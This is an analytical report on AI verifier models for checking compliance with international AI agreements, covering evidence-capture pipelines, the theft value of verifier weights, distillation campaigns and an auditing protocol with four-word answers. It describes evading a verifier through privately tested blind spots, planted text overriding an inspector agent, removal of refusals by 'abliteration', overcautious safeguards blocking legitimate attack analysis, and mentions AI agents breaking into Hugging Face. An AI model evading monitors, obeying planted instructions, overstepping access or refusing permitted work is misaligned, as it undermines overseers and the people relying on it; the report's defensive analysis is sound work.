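# Capable AI verifiers as targets for theft: how strong to make them and how to guard them

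## What a verifier model does and where its weights are kept

A verifier model is an AI model that would help states check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit advanced AI. It would examine evidence from another state's data centres and report whether that state is keeping the agreement. No two states share such a model today. So far there are a handful of design proposals, some experiments on related problems, and the older experience of nuclear arms control, where inspectors had to confirm that a warhead was real without learning its design.

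A model good enough to tell whether a rival is cheating is probably good at many other things, so it may be worth stealing. A thief would take its weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its work well. The software that runs the model is short by comparison, and much of it is public. Anyone who copies the weights can therefore run the model on their own machines and alter it as they like, and the owner has no way to get the copy back. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket drive.

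In this report, the monitored state is the one whose data centres and models are inspected, and the inspecting state is the one that demands the inspection. Engineers usually call them the prover and the verifier, which is confusing when the verifier is also a piece of software. In a treaty between equals, each state would have both roles.

Reading the records of what a data centre's chips have been doing would be the simplest way to check it, but those records contain customers' conversations, companies' training data and the weights of unreleased models. A rival's intelligence service would be eager to read them. So the inspecting state needs a reliable answer without seeing the records, and the monitored state needs to be sure that only the answer gets out.

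### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are the two states that such an agreement would most need to bind, but their talks have not reached the point of needing a verifier. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Two years later, after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI, but gave neither an agenda nor a date (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that a round of talks had taken place by 24 September. A summit in Washington that month then produced a channel for reporting AI incidents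 and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

Specialists expect little more than a hotline from this. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be one trigger for a warning. He added that both governments would first need to require their companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

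Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that before the meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed sharing good practice in testing advanced models among the aims for the dialogue. Afterwards he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the meeting contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more vaguely for AI to remain "under human control". Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and the two sides have yet to decide which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep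 humans in charge of military AI*.

None of these understandings limits what either country may train or deploy. The pledge on military decisions would also be a poor first case for any verifier, because the evidence is in command systems that neither side is likely to open to inspection. The discussions of common testing practice are more relevant, because states that want to approve each other's models would first need to agree on tests.

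### Mechanical checks and judgement checks

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes in detail what there might be to check if the talks went further. It is a 2026 working draft from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Cankaya published it half-finished, with questions to experts throughout, hoping readers would correct it. The draft lists rules that rival states might adopt. Developers would keep their models' written reasoning legible to humans, register every model during and after training, and deploy only models on an approved list. Nobody would use AI for certain purposes, such as covert influence campaigns or helping unapproved users with weapons of mass destruction.

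Some of these checks are mechanical. With the right records, a program can compare and recalculate to determine whether a stored record matches the fingerprint taken when the data was transmitted, whether the model that ran is on the approved list, and whether the chips were training a model or serving one to users. Such a program needs no more understanding than a calculator has. Cankaya describes the approved-list check as "unambiguous and deterministic".

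Other questions require judgement, such as whether a batch of outputs amounts to forbidden use, what kind of data went into training, or whether a new model should be added to the list. In Cankaya's hardest case, the monitored state runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The fingerprints match, the model is on the list and the chips were serving users, as declared. Every mechanical check passes, and the violation can be detected only from the meaning of the text. Keyword filters are a poor substitute for reading the text, especially when someone is trying to evade them.

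"Inspector agents" are AI models that read the evidence in place of human inspectors. They have drawn interest for two reasons. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, which would be too many for people to read. Human inspectors would also remember a rival's secrets after leaving the building, whereas a machine's memory can be wiped.

Whether a check takes interpretation or only arithmetic depends partly on the evidence. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, distinguished training from serving. This took some interpretation because Claude had only indirect signs, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. With the actual traffic and the means to recompute it, a verifier can answer the same question by arithmetic.

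Only the checks that require judgement create the theft problem, so states could avoid it by agreeing only on rules that can be checked mechanically, such as a cap on the total computation used in a training run. Cankaya thinks these caps reveal too little to stop covert development. If such caps are enough, states have much less need for a capable verifier.

### From the network tap to the verdict

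Cankaya separates the capture of evidence from its evaluation. Simple devices record everything, and the demanding analysis happens later, on a random sample.

1. A passive splitter, in its simplest form two glass fibres fused together, copies the light on the network link between a group of AI servers and the outside. A device without software, the network tap, turns the copied traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data: the same data always give the same hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The tap signs the hashes and makes no attempt to interpret the traffic.

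2. The hashes go to both states. The monitored state recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to be sure that the tap is sending nothing else. Its equipment also converts the outgoing light into electrical signals and back again, which strips out any message hidden in the light itself. The full records stay with the monitored state, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic was.

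3. At any later time the inspecting state picks some hashes at random and demands the records behind them. The demand travels over a link that carries data in one direction only.

4. The monitored state feeds those records into the auditing environment, an isolated set of machines from which only an agreed result may leave. This consists of at least three small clusters: one that the monitored state trusts, one that the inspecting state trusts and one that a third party trusts. They come from different supply chains and share as little design as possible. Each cluster checks the records against the hashes and then reruns the computation, to see whether the declared model really produced the recorded output.

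5. Each cluster screens the reconstructed workload for breaches of the rules. This is where an inspector agent would do its reading.

6. The clusters compare results, and nothing leaves unless all of them match. If all is well, the result may consist of the challenged hashes and nothing more. If not, it may point to the hashes of the suspicious records.

The process can also stop early. A record that is missing, or that does not match its hash, counts as an outright failure by the monitored state. A rerun with a different output leads to an investigation, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Disagreement between clusters blocks the result and also starts an investigation. Cankaya leaves open how such investigations would end, which is a serious gap. A state could cheat with little risk if it could blame every anomaly on a technical fault, but the treaty would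 soon collapse if the inspecting state treated every fault as cheating.

The design relies on random sampling. If a fraction p of workloads breaks the rules and the inspecting state checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1 per cent of workloads break the rules, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching one. If 0.1 per cent do, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. Neither number grows with the size of the data centre. Cankaya assumes that states will want to keep their cheating secret, so a cheating state has to escape detection every time.

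The formula holds only if every check finds the violation when there is one. That is a reasonable assumption for a hash comparison but much less so for a judgement. If an inspector agent recognises only half of the violations it sees, the chance of finding at least one with 300 checks at a 1 per cent violation rate falls from 95 to about 78 per cent, and restoring it to 95 per cent takes roughly 600 checks. These figures assume that the misses are random. If the agent always misses a particular kind of violation and the monitored state knows which kind, the state can commit only that kind, and more checks do not help.

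Cankaya does not specify which model should do the inspecting, and lists the model's robustness as an open problem. For example, evidence from the monitored state might contain planted text that overrides the agent's instructions. The nearest precedent in the draft is Agentic Witnessing, a protocol in which a language model reads private files and may return only one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error.

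### The inspector in the monitored state's building

Cankaya puts all three clusters inside the monitored state's own data centre so that confidential records never leave the facility, even in encrypted form. The inspector agent has to run where the records are, and it cannot run without its weights. The inspecting state's model would therefore be in a building that its rival owns, though Cankaya does not emphasize this.

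The design exposes the weights in two other ways. First, the clusters must produce identical results, and the surest way to get identical judgements is to run the same model on each, which puts one copy of the weights on the cluster that the monitored state supplied. The states could instead bring three different models, but these will not always reach the same verdict, and each split verdict halts the process and triggers an investigation. Second, the monitored state may watch everything that enters through the one-way link for challenges, so it would obtain any weights sent that way unencrypted. Cankaya asks how to feed code and instructions into the auditing environment securely, but leaves the question to the reader.

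The number of copies of the verifier grows with the number of data centres monitored under the treaty. Ten data centres, each with its own auditing environment of three clusters, would need thirty copies, one per cluster.

Theft would still be difficult. An auditing environment might fill as little as three server racks, and Cankaya wants it behind an air gap, under continuous physical monitoring, with far stricter limits on stray signals than the rest of the building. Some of those precautions would also hinder a thief, but Cankaya designed them against other dangers. The draft's threat model covers a monitored state that secretly breaks the rules and an inspecting state that tries to steal the monitored state's secrets. A monitored state that wants to steal the verifier model is a further adversary, and it has the advantage of owning the premises.

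Running the verifier in a shared auditing environment at another site would keep its weights out of the rival's building. Cankaya mentions this option, which would also leave fewer sites to guard, but the rival would have to send its confidential records there. The shared environment therefore puts the rival's records within the inspector's reach, while running the verifier in the rival's building puts the weights within the rival's reach.

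Cryptography does not obviously remove the difficulty. Cankaya's fallback plan relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove the result of a computation without revealing the private data used in it. These proofs are slow for now. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). In this scheme, the monitored state also computes the proof. That is fine for a mechanical rerun of its own model, but to prove what an inspector agent concluded, the state would have to run the inspector and therefore hold its weights.

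### A model as the trusted third party

Cankaya's clusters exist because neither state trusts the other's machines. Another approach is to find one model that both sides trust. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, Google and Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes this under the name Trusted Capable Model Environments. Its simplest example is an old cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their fortunes. They agree on a model, a fixed prompt, and rules that each input must be a whole number of limited size and the output must be either "first" or "second". Each millionaire enters a figure, and both see the one-word answer.

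Cryptographers solved that puzzle decades ago. The proposal is for tasks that nobody can write down as a formula, where the data are messy and the question is in ordinary language. The judgement checks in a treaty fit this description. The environment has to meet three conditions: the model must keep nothing from one use to the next, data must flow only along fixed paths that the parties can verify, and the model must be both able to do the task and trustworthy. In a thought experiment, Shumailov and colleagues describe a model built into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, seal it off from radio signals, reset it by cutting the power, and restrict it to answering with a number from one to ten.

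They acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one because it rests on how a model behaves rather than on a mathematical proof. Even the thought experiment may be too optimistic for rival states. Cankaya advises researchers to give up on processors that two adversaries could both trust, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and failed at anything beyond very simple chips. A model with billions of weights is unlikely to be easier to certify, and Cankaya considers detecting hidden backdoors in models an unsolved problem.

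Shumailov and colleagues think a first version is possible now with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide their contents and can prove which code they run. But they note that the protected modes on current AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, unlike those on ordinary processors, do not keep data in memory confidential, and that operators have to cut the power to be sure no earlier data remains. Cankaya rejects relying on such hardware between rival states on more basic grounds, because each side would have to believe that a commercial chip maker can resist foreign governments and its own.

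The proposal also leaves open the custody arrangement, meaning who holds the weights, where, who guards them and who may run them. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host, but note that no standard for this exists. Their requirements are also in tension. The parties can fully verify which model is running only if someone discloses the code and the model, which in practice limits the method to models with public weights. The researchers sketch a workaround that uses a public model to vouch for a private one. Yet they hesitate to recommend public models, because anyone could then search offline for inputs that fool the model.

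## What a thief gains from a verifier's weights

Under Cankaya's design, the verifier model's weights would sit in a building that a rival owns. How much this should worry the inspecting state depends on the weights' theft value, which is what a thief would gain from them beyond what it already has or could get openly. A thief can already download good models for free. It could also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, as some companies do. This method, called distillation, doesn't require a break-in.

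A verifier's stolen weights could give a thief general AI ability, a private copy of the verifier to test violations on, and any dangerous or secret knowledge the model needed for its work. These gains appeal to different thieves and lose value at different speeds.

### General ability

A thief gains general ability only if the verifier is better than the best model the thief could already use, which is the stronger of its own best model and the best model with public weights. If the verifier scores v on some test, the thief's best model scores o and the best public model scores w, the gain is v − max(o, w), or zero if that is negative.

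Epoch AI, a research institute, combines a model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, scored 167. The top score has been rising by about 15 points a year, and since January 2026 the best public models have trailed by four months on average, or about 5 points. By this rough estimate, public models would be near 162, and a verifier at 157 would have no general ability worth stealing.

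However, Epoch AI measured a wider gap of 8 points on average, which would place the best public models nearer 159. Its earlier estimate, a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, has the same mismatch. The mismatch probably arises because the leading models improve in jumps. If the leader goes from 150 to 158 in January and a public model reaches 152 in February, the lag is one month but the gap is 6 points. The gap in points is the better measure of what a thief gains, because a thief who takes the leader's weights gets the whole jump.

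A verifier at 157 would be only 2 points below 159, and the index is less precise than that. For example, Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

Public models may also look better on published tests than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public and closed models on 17 tests. Public models lagged by four to six months on tests with published questions, and by eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on. At 15 points a year, a lag of eight to ten months is 10 to 12.5 points, which would put the best public models between 154.5 and 157. This conversion is crude because the 17 tests are not the index, but it suggests that a verifier at 157 could be slightly better than anything a thief could download, so a score of about 154 would be safer.

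Any such limit would have to rise as the best models improve. By November 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, according to the AI commentator Zvi in *AI #195*. A rule that the verifier must score at least 13 points below the leading model would stay useful longer than a fixed number.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts public models' lag in cyber ability at six to seven months, longer than their lag on the general index. A verifier that reads code well, because its job includes looking for hidden programs, could be worth stealing for hacking even if it is unremarkable overall.

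### Who can use it

The gain also depends on the thief. The table below compares a verifier that scores 157 with one that scores 167, the same as the leader, if public models score 159. The thieves' scores are hypothetical.

| Thief | Best model without theft | Gain from a verifier at 157 | Gain from a verifier at 167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State near the frontier, own model at 165 | 165 | 0 | 2 |
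| Trailing state, own model at 150 | 159 (public) | 0 | 8 |
| Criminal group without a model | 159 (public) | 0 | 8 |

Public models greatly reduce what a thief gains. Without them, the trailing state would gain 7 points from even the weaker verifier, and the criminal group would gain an entire modern model.

The trailing state and the criminal group gain the same number of points, but the state can do much more with them. Epoch AI compares 8 points to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A state that closed a gap of that size overnight would match the leader for a while and be ahead of every other trailing state. It would also have the data centres to run thousands of copies of the model.

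A criminal group would have trouble running the model at scale. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs 25 of them. A well-funded gang could rent that many, but running a few copies would not support much of a business.

So far, criminals seem to prefer stealing access to models that somebody else is running. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes this practice, which Google's security researchers call "LLMJacking". Hackers steal a company's credentials for a commercial model and resell the access, while the victim pays the bill. Google's researchers saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. Stealing access is more convenient than stealing weights because the thief doesn't have to supply the computers that run the model.

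A monitored state has plenty of computers, but the treaty would make it harder to run a stolen verifier on them. If the rules include a list of approved models, a stolen verifier running in a monitored data centre would fail the mechanical check against that list. The state would have to run it on chips that the inspectors do not know about. General ability is useful mainly at scale, which would require a large hidden data centre, and treaty monitoring should be best at finding those.

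China would probably gain more from stealing an American verifier than the United States would from stealing a Chinese one. Moonshot, a Chinese company, acknowledges that its strongest public model, Kimi K3, trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Z.ai, another Chinese company, makes the public model that scores highest on Epoch AI's cyber index. Unless Chinese developers are holding back something much stronger, an American verifier at 167 would give China about 8 points, while a Chinese verifier at 159 would add nothing to the United States' general ability. The United States would then have a good reason to send a model well below its best, even if China felt free to send its best.

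### Evasion value

Stolen weights help a cheating state evade the verifier by letting it test in private what the verifier would pass or flag. The state can try as many variations as it likes on its own machines and use only those that pass. Without the weights, it can learn about the verifier only through attempts that might expose it.

Private testing undermines random sampling. At a 1 per cent violation rate, 300 checks would normally give a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation. If the monitored state has used private testing to find a kind of violation that the verifier recognises only one time in twenty, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. The inspecting state would still believe it was 95 per cent, because the results would look the same.

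The value of stolen weights for evading a verifier hardly depends on the model's general capability. A verifier far below the best public models has no general ability worth stealing, but the monitored state would still want to know its blind spots, and a weaker model probably has more of them. A few dozen hidden chips are enough to test the stolen weights for blind spots, and inspectors are unlikely to find those chips.

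Other thieves have little use for a stolen verifier. A criminal group is not bound by a treaty, so it could only sell the weights to a state that is.

The inspecting state has two advantages over a thief who wants to evade inspection. First, once it learns that somebody has copied the weights, it can switch to another verifier, even if it never identifies the thief. The stolen model would still be generally capable but would lose most of its value for evasion, so the thief must keep the theft secret. Second, since the inspecting state may demand old records, it could run a sample from last year through this year's model. The monitored state would then have to deceive a verifier that did not exist when it cheated.

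Rechecking old records with a new verifier helps more the more the new model differs from the old one. If the inspecting state retrains the old verifier on much the same data, the new version may have many of the same blind spots. The treaty would also have to require the monitored state to keep its records long enough to be rechecked.

Publishing the weights would remove their theft value by definition, but not the danger of private testing.

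### Dangerous and secret knowledge

A verifier that enforces a ban on helping unapproved users with weapons of mass destruction has to recognise such help, even when somebody has split it into innocent-looking pieces. A model that can tell a working step from a useless one contains some knowledge of how to build the weapon.

The model's safeguards would not keep a thief from using this knowledge. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals, a process called "abliteration". Hugging Face, the main site for sharing public models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS that safeguards on models with public weights are "effectively meaningless".

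A verifier might not have strong refusals. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, including Claude Opus. Their safeguards mistook the analysis for an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used public models instead. A verifier with the same safeguards would refuse to read the most important evidence. Its developer would probably loosen the safeguards so that it could do its job, and a thief would then not need to loosen them.

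How much a thief learns from a stolen verifier depends on what public models can already provide. Mindgard, a company that sells security for AI systems, spent a week manipulating Moonshot's public model Kimi 2.6 until it produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. This is Mindgard's own account, and instructions that look convincing may not work. Still, if a verifier contains only the knowledge that an ordinary model gets from the internet, stealing it would give a thief little more.

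The inspecting state could train the verifier on classified material, such as real weapon designs or reports on past weapons programmes. This would make it better at recognising violations but much more dangerous if stolen, because it would contain what a terrorist group or a state without such weapons would most want. A nuclear power would gain less from the designs. It might be more interested in learning from the model which signs of cheating the inspecting state looks for and what that state's intelligence services have seen.

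Unlike evasion value, this component of theft value is therefore largely the inspecting state's choice. If the state gives the verifier no secrets, a thief cannot get any from the weights. Removing dangerous knowledge after training would also reduce the value, if a thief could not restore that knowledge.

### How long the value lasts

Stolen weights do not improve by themselves, so a thief's advantage shrinks as public models get better. Suppose a thief takes a verifier at 167 when the best public models are at 159. If public models gain 15 points a year, they catch up after 8/15 of a year, or a little over six months. A verifier at 162 would lose its advantage in less than three months.

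The thief's total gain shrinks faster than the gap. If the advantage each month is proportional to the gap that month, the total is the area of a triangle, G²/(2r), where G is the gap at the time of the theft and r is the yearly rise of public models. A gap of 8 points gives a total of about 2.1 point-years, and a gap of 3 points gives 0.3. Narrowing the gap from 8 points to 3 by weakening the verifier would remove about 85 per cent of what a thief could gain in general ability. A thief who needs two months to get the stronger model running would lose more than half of the total.

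All of this assumes that public models keep improving at the recent rate, which a treaty to limit advanced AI might prevent. If the treaty slowed public models to 5 points a year, the 8-point gap would last 19 months and the total would triple. If it stopped progress or banned the release of stronger public models, the gap would never close. An effective treaty would therefore make a capable verifier more valuable to steal. Arguments that stolen weights soon lose their value come from a period of very fast progress, and they may not hold under a treaty, which is when a shared verifier would be used.

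If an inspecting state installed a new verifier every six months, each at the leader's level, there would always be a recent model in the rival's building to steal. Regular replacement is still attractive because it limits how useful stolen weights are for evading the verifier, so there is a tradeoff unless each new model also stays well below the leader's level.

Dangerous knowledge in a verifier's weights is worth stealing until public models have it too, which might take a few months for general chemistry and decades for a classified weapon design.

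### When theft pays

A state that gains from the weights still has to decide whether to risk stealing them. As a simplification, theft pays when

p × V > c + d × L

where p is the chance that the theft succeeds, V is the theft value, c is the cost of the attempt, d is the chance that somebody identifies the thief and L is what the thief loses if that happens.

The idea of an adversary who cheats unless it is likely to be caught comes from cryptography. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described such "covert adversaries" in 2007, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Until then, cryptographers had mostly designed protocols against either opponents who follow the rules but try to learn what they can from the messages they see, or opponents who will do anything at all. Aumann and Lindell thought many companies and governments fell in between, and they designed protocols that catch a cheat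 with at least some fixed probability. This weaker guarantee made the protocols much faster.

Their probability of detection follows from a mathematical proof, but for a theft of weights, d is a guess. It combines at least two uncertain steps, since the owner has to notice the theft and then work out who did it. If the owner would notice half of all thefts and could attribute 60 per cent of those, d is 0.3.

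In an example with invented numbers, a trailing state has a 20 per cent chance of success, would spend $50 million on the attempt, and has a 30 per cent chance of being identified, in which case it would lose $1,000 million. The right-hand side, in millions of dollars, is 50 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 350 for any verifier.

- A weak verifier, with some evasion value but no useful general ability, is worth 500 to the thief. The expected gain is 0.2 × 500 = 100, and theft does not pay.

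- A strong verifier at the level of the leading model is worth 5,000. The expected gain is 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000, and theft pays almost three times over.

With these numbers, the guards and penalties are enough to deter theft unless the verifier is worth more than 1,750.

To deter theft of the strong verifier through better guarding, the inspecting state would have to cut the thief's chance of success from 20 per cent to below 7. RAND's security levels are one way to grade such protection. The state could instead raise the chance of identifying the thief to 95 per cent, but that looks hopeless because copying the weights leaves the original in place. Raising the penalty to about 3,200 would also work, but only if the thief believed it. The heaviest penalty available is usually to end the treaty, and an inspecting state that values the treaty may hesitate to do so over one stolen model. Weakening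 the verifier is the only one of these options that doesn't depend on detection or on carrying out a threat, although it may make the verifier less accurate.

The condition assumes that the thief weighs gains against losses, makes a single attempt and knows the odds. Real intelligence services can try repeatedly, and they may overestimate their chances. The values also differ between thieves. A criminal group in a country that will not extradite it has little to lose, so L is small, but it also has little ability to use the weights.

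A more serious problem is that L can fall close to zero. A state that has already decided to leave the treaty no longer fears losing it. If the auditing environment is in that state's own data centre, it can send in soldiers to take the machines. Everyone would know who did it, but d × L would still be close to zero because the state has already given up what the penalty would take away. Its decision would then depend only on whether p × V exceeds c. The machines' encryption and tamper protection might still keep p low, but the political deterrent would be gone. An inspecting state should therefore choose a verifier that it could bear to lose on the day the treaty ends, when a rival racing ahead would value the weights most.

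### What thieves have taken so far

Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, published by Reuters, reports that Ro Khanna wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and on their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. The companies and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately comment.

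Khanna's warning is right about the moment of the theft, when whoever copied the leading model would have it too. Keeping up with the developer would be harder, because its lead also consists of chips, researchers and unreleased work, which don't come with the weights. By the arithmetic above, the thief's advantage over public models would be gone in about half a year, unless progress slowed or the thief used the time to build something better.

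Alper also reported that few cases of weight theft are known, although OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models. The small number of known thefts could mean that weights are hard to steal, that distillation is cheap enough to make theft unnecessary, or that owners don't notice thefts because copying leaves the original weights in place. It is therefore weak evidence about p and almost no evidence about d.

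Some known leaks of model weights involved people with legitimate access. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Both cases are closer to a verifier's situation than a remote hack would be, because a verifier in a rival's building will have people near it who are allowed to be there.

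U.S. Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley raised the same worry in April 2026, when they wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage (Senator Jim Banks's office, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). In their letter to Amazon, they asked how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights and how the company watches for insider threats (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal, but asking who has privileged access is sensible for any custody arrangement.

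The most recent case is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that a break-in in early October had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) adds that these included the weights of a few customers' unfinished models. The hackers belonged to a criminal group that wanted money and were probably after credentials to resell. The weights seem to have been a by-product, and nothing suggests that any came from a leading model.

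Hackers broke into Fireworks a second time on 24 October. This time they breached an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, and from there entered Fireworks' own systems. States that put a shared verifier with a neutral host would take on the same risk, since the weights would be only as safe as the least secure company connected to the machines.

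## Copying a verifier through its answers or its network link

A thief can copy a verifier model remotely in two ways. One is distillation, which means training another model on the verifier's answers. The other is to take control of the server that runs the verifier and send the weights out a little at a time, hidden in ordinary traffic. Both need a lot of output, and a verifier can do its job with very little.

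### Distillation in 2026

In distillation, the developer of a weaker model sends a large number of prompts to a stronger one, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Long answers are the most useful, especially if they include the steps of the reasoning. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic explained in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In the same post, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

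On 10 June Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee, about a bigger campaign. According to Euronext, operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 26 exchanges a day for each account, no more than a busy customer might have. The operators were trying to copy Claude's skill in software engineering and in reasoning through tasks independently, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

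Anthropic competes with these firms, but others have made similar claims. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The firms allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from.

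The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, the best public models may be only a few months behind the leading models partly because they were trained on data from them. But some details in the advisory look careless. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. R1 came out in early 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3.

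Euronext reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter. Beijing warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

Distillation may not break American export rules. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through its interface "is not exporting the model". The White House had called unauthorised distillation "unacceptable" in an April memo. In that memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distilled products could appear to match the originals on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. "Appear" is probably the right word, since distillation imitates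 a model without copying its weights. States that share a verifier would need to ban its distillation explicitly or make it impractical.

The advisory's remedies would not help the states much. The agencies advise AI companies to watch for unusual accounts, share intelligence with each other, and subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation. But a shared verifier has only two users, both known, and it cannot give a suspected distiller worse answers because the treaty depends on those answers. The states can instead keep the answers short. Customers of a commercial model pay for long answers, but an inspecting state mainly needs to know whether a record passes.

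### An auditor with four answers

Antony Rowstron, of the British research agency ARIA, built a system that works this way (*Agentic Witnessing*, 2026). He designed it for cases such as a journal wanting to check the code behind a paper when the researchers will not disclose it.

The audit uses three AI agents. One acts for the party that wants the audit (in a treaty, the inspecting state) and breaks a broad question into narrow ones. Another acts for the owner of the files (in a treaty, the monitored state) and hands over files on request. The third, the auditor, has the role of the verifier model. It runs in a trusted execution environment, reads the files and answers each question with true, false, unsure or error.

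Before the audit, the owner hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. The auditor stops if a file does not match its hash, so the owner cannot change a file unnoticed once the questions begin. The owner also limits the number of questions, for example to 40, and the auditor's file requests per question, for example to 50. Both sides add each request and reply to a running hash and sign it. A fixed filter blocks anything except the four permitted words.

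Each answer is one of four options and carries at most 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, too few to disclose a 256-bit encryption key or a company's code. The party that asked receives a signed certificate for each question. The auditor's reasoning goes into a longer log that only the owner can decrypt.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, with five questions about each. The first two were whether the code implements the paper and whether there is good evidence that the code produced the results. With the right paper, 37 of the 42 answers to these two questions were yes, and the other five seemed correct when a human checked them. With a different paper picked at random, all 42 were no. Each audit with the right paper took 20 to 85 minutes.

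The remaining questions, which required more judgement, were whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper should not have affected these answers, because the code was the same, but 18 of the 63 (29 per cent) changed. Rowstron's figure of less than 20 per cent is only correct if the total includes the first two questions. Many of a treaty's judgement checks would resemble the questions with unstable answers, and an error rate like this would regularly produce false accusations and missed violations.

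As a control, Rowstron gave Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant, full access to the code and the papers. It disagreed with 11 of the 105 original answers, all of them to the later questions. In one case, the auditor had faulted a project for insecure home-made cryptography, but Gemini CLI found that it only used a standard library, and used it correctly. In another, the auditor had judged a project complete, but Gemini CLI found that its source files were empty skeletons. Both systems ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement on the other 94 answers is weak evidence that those were right.

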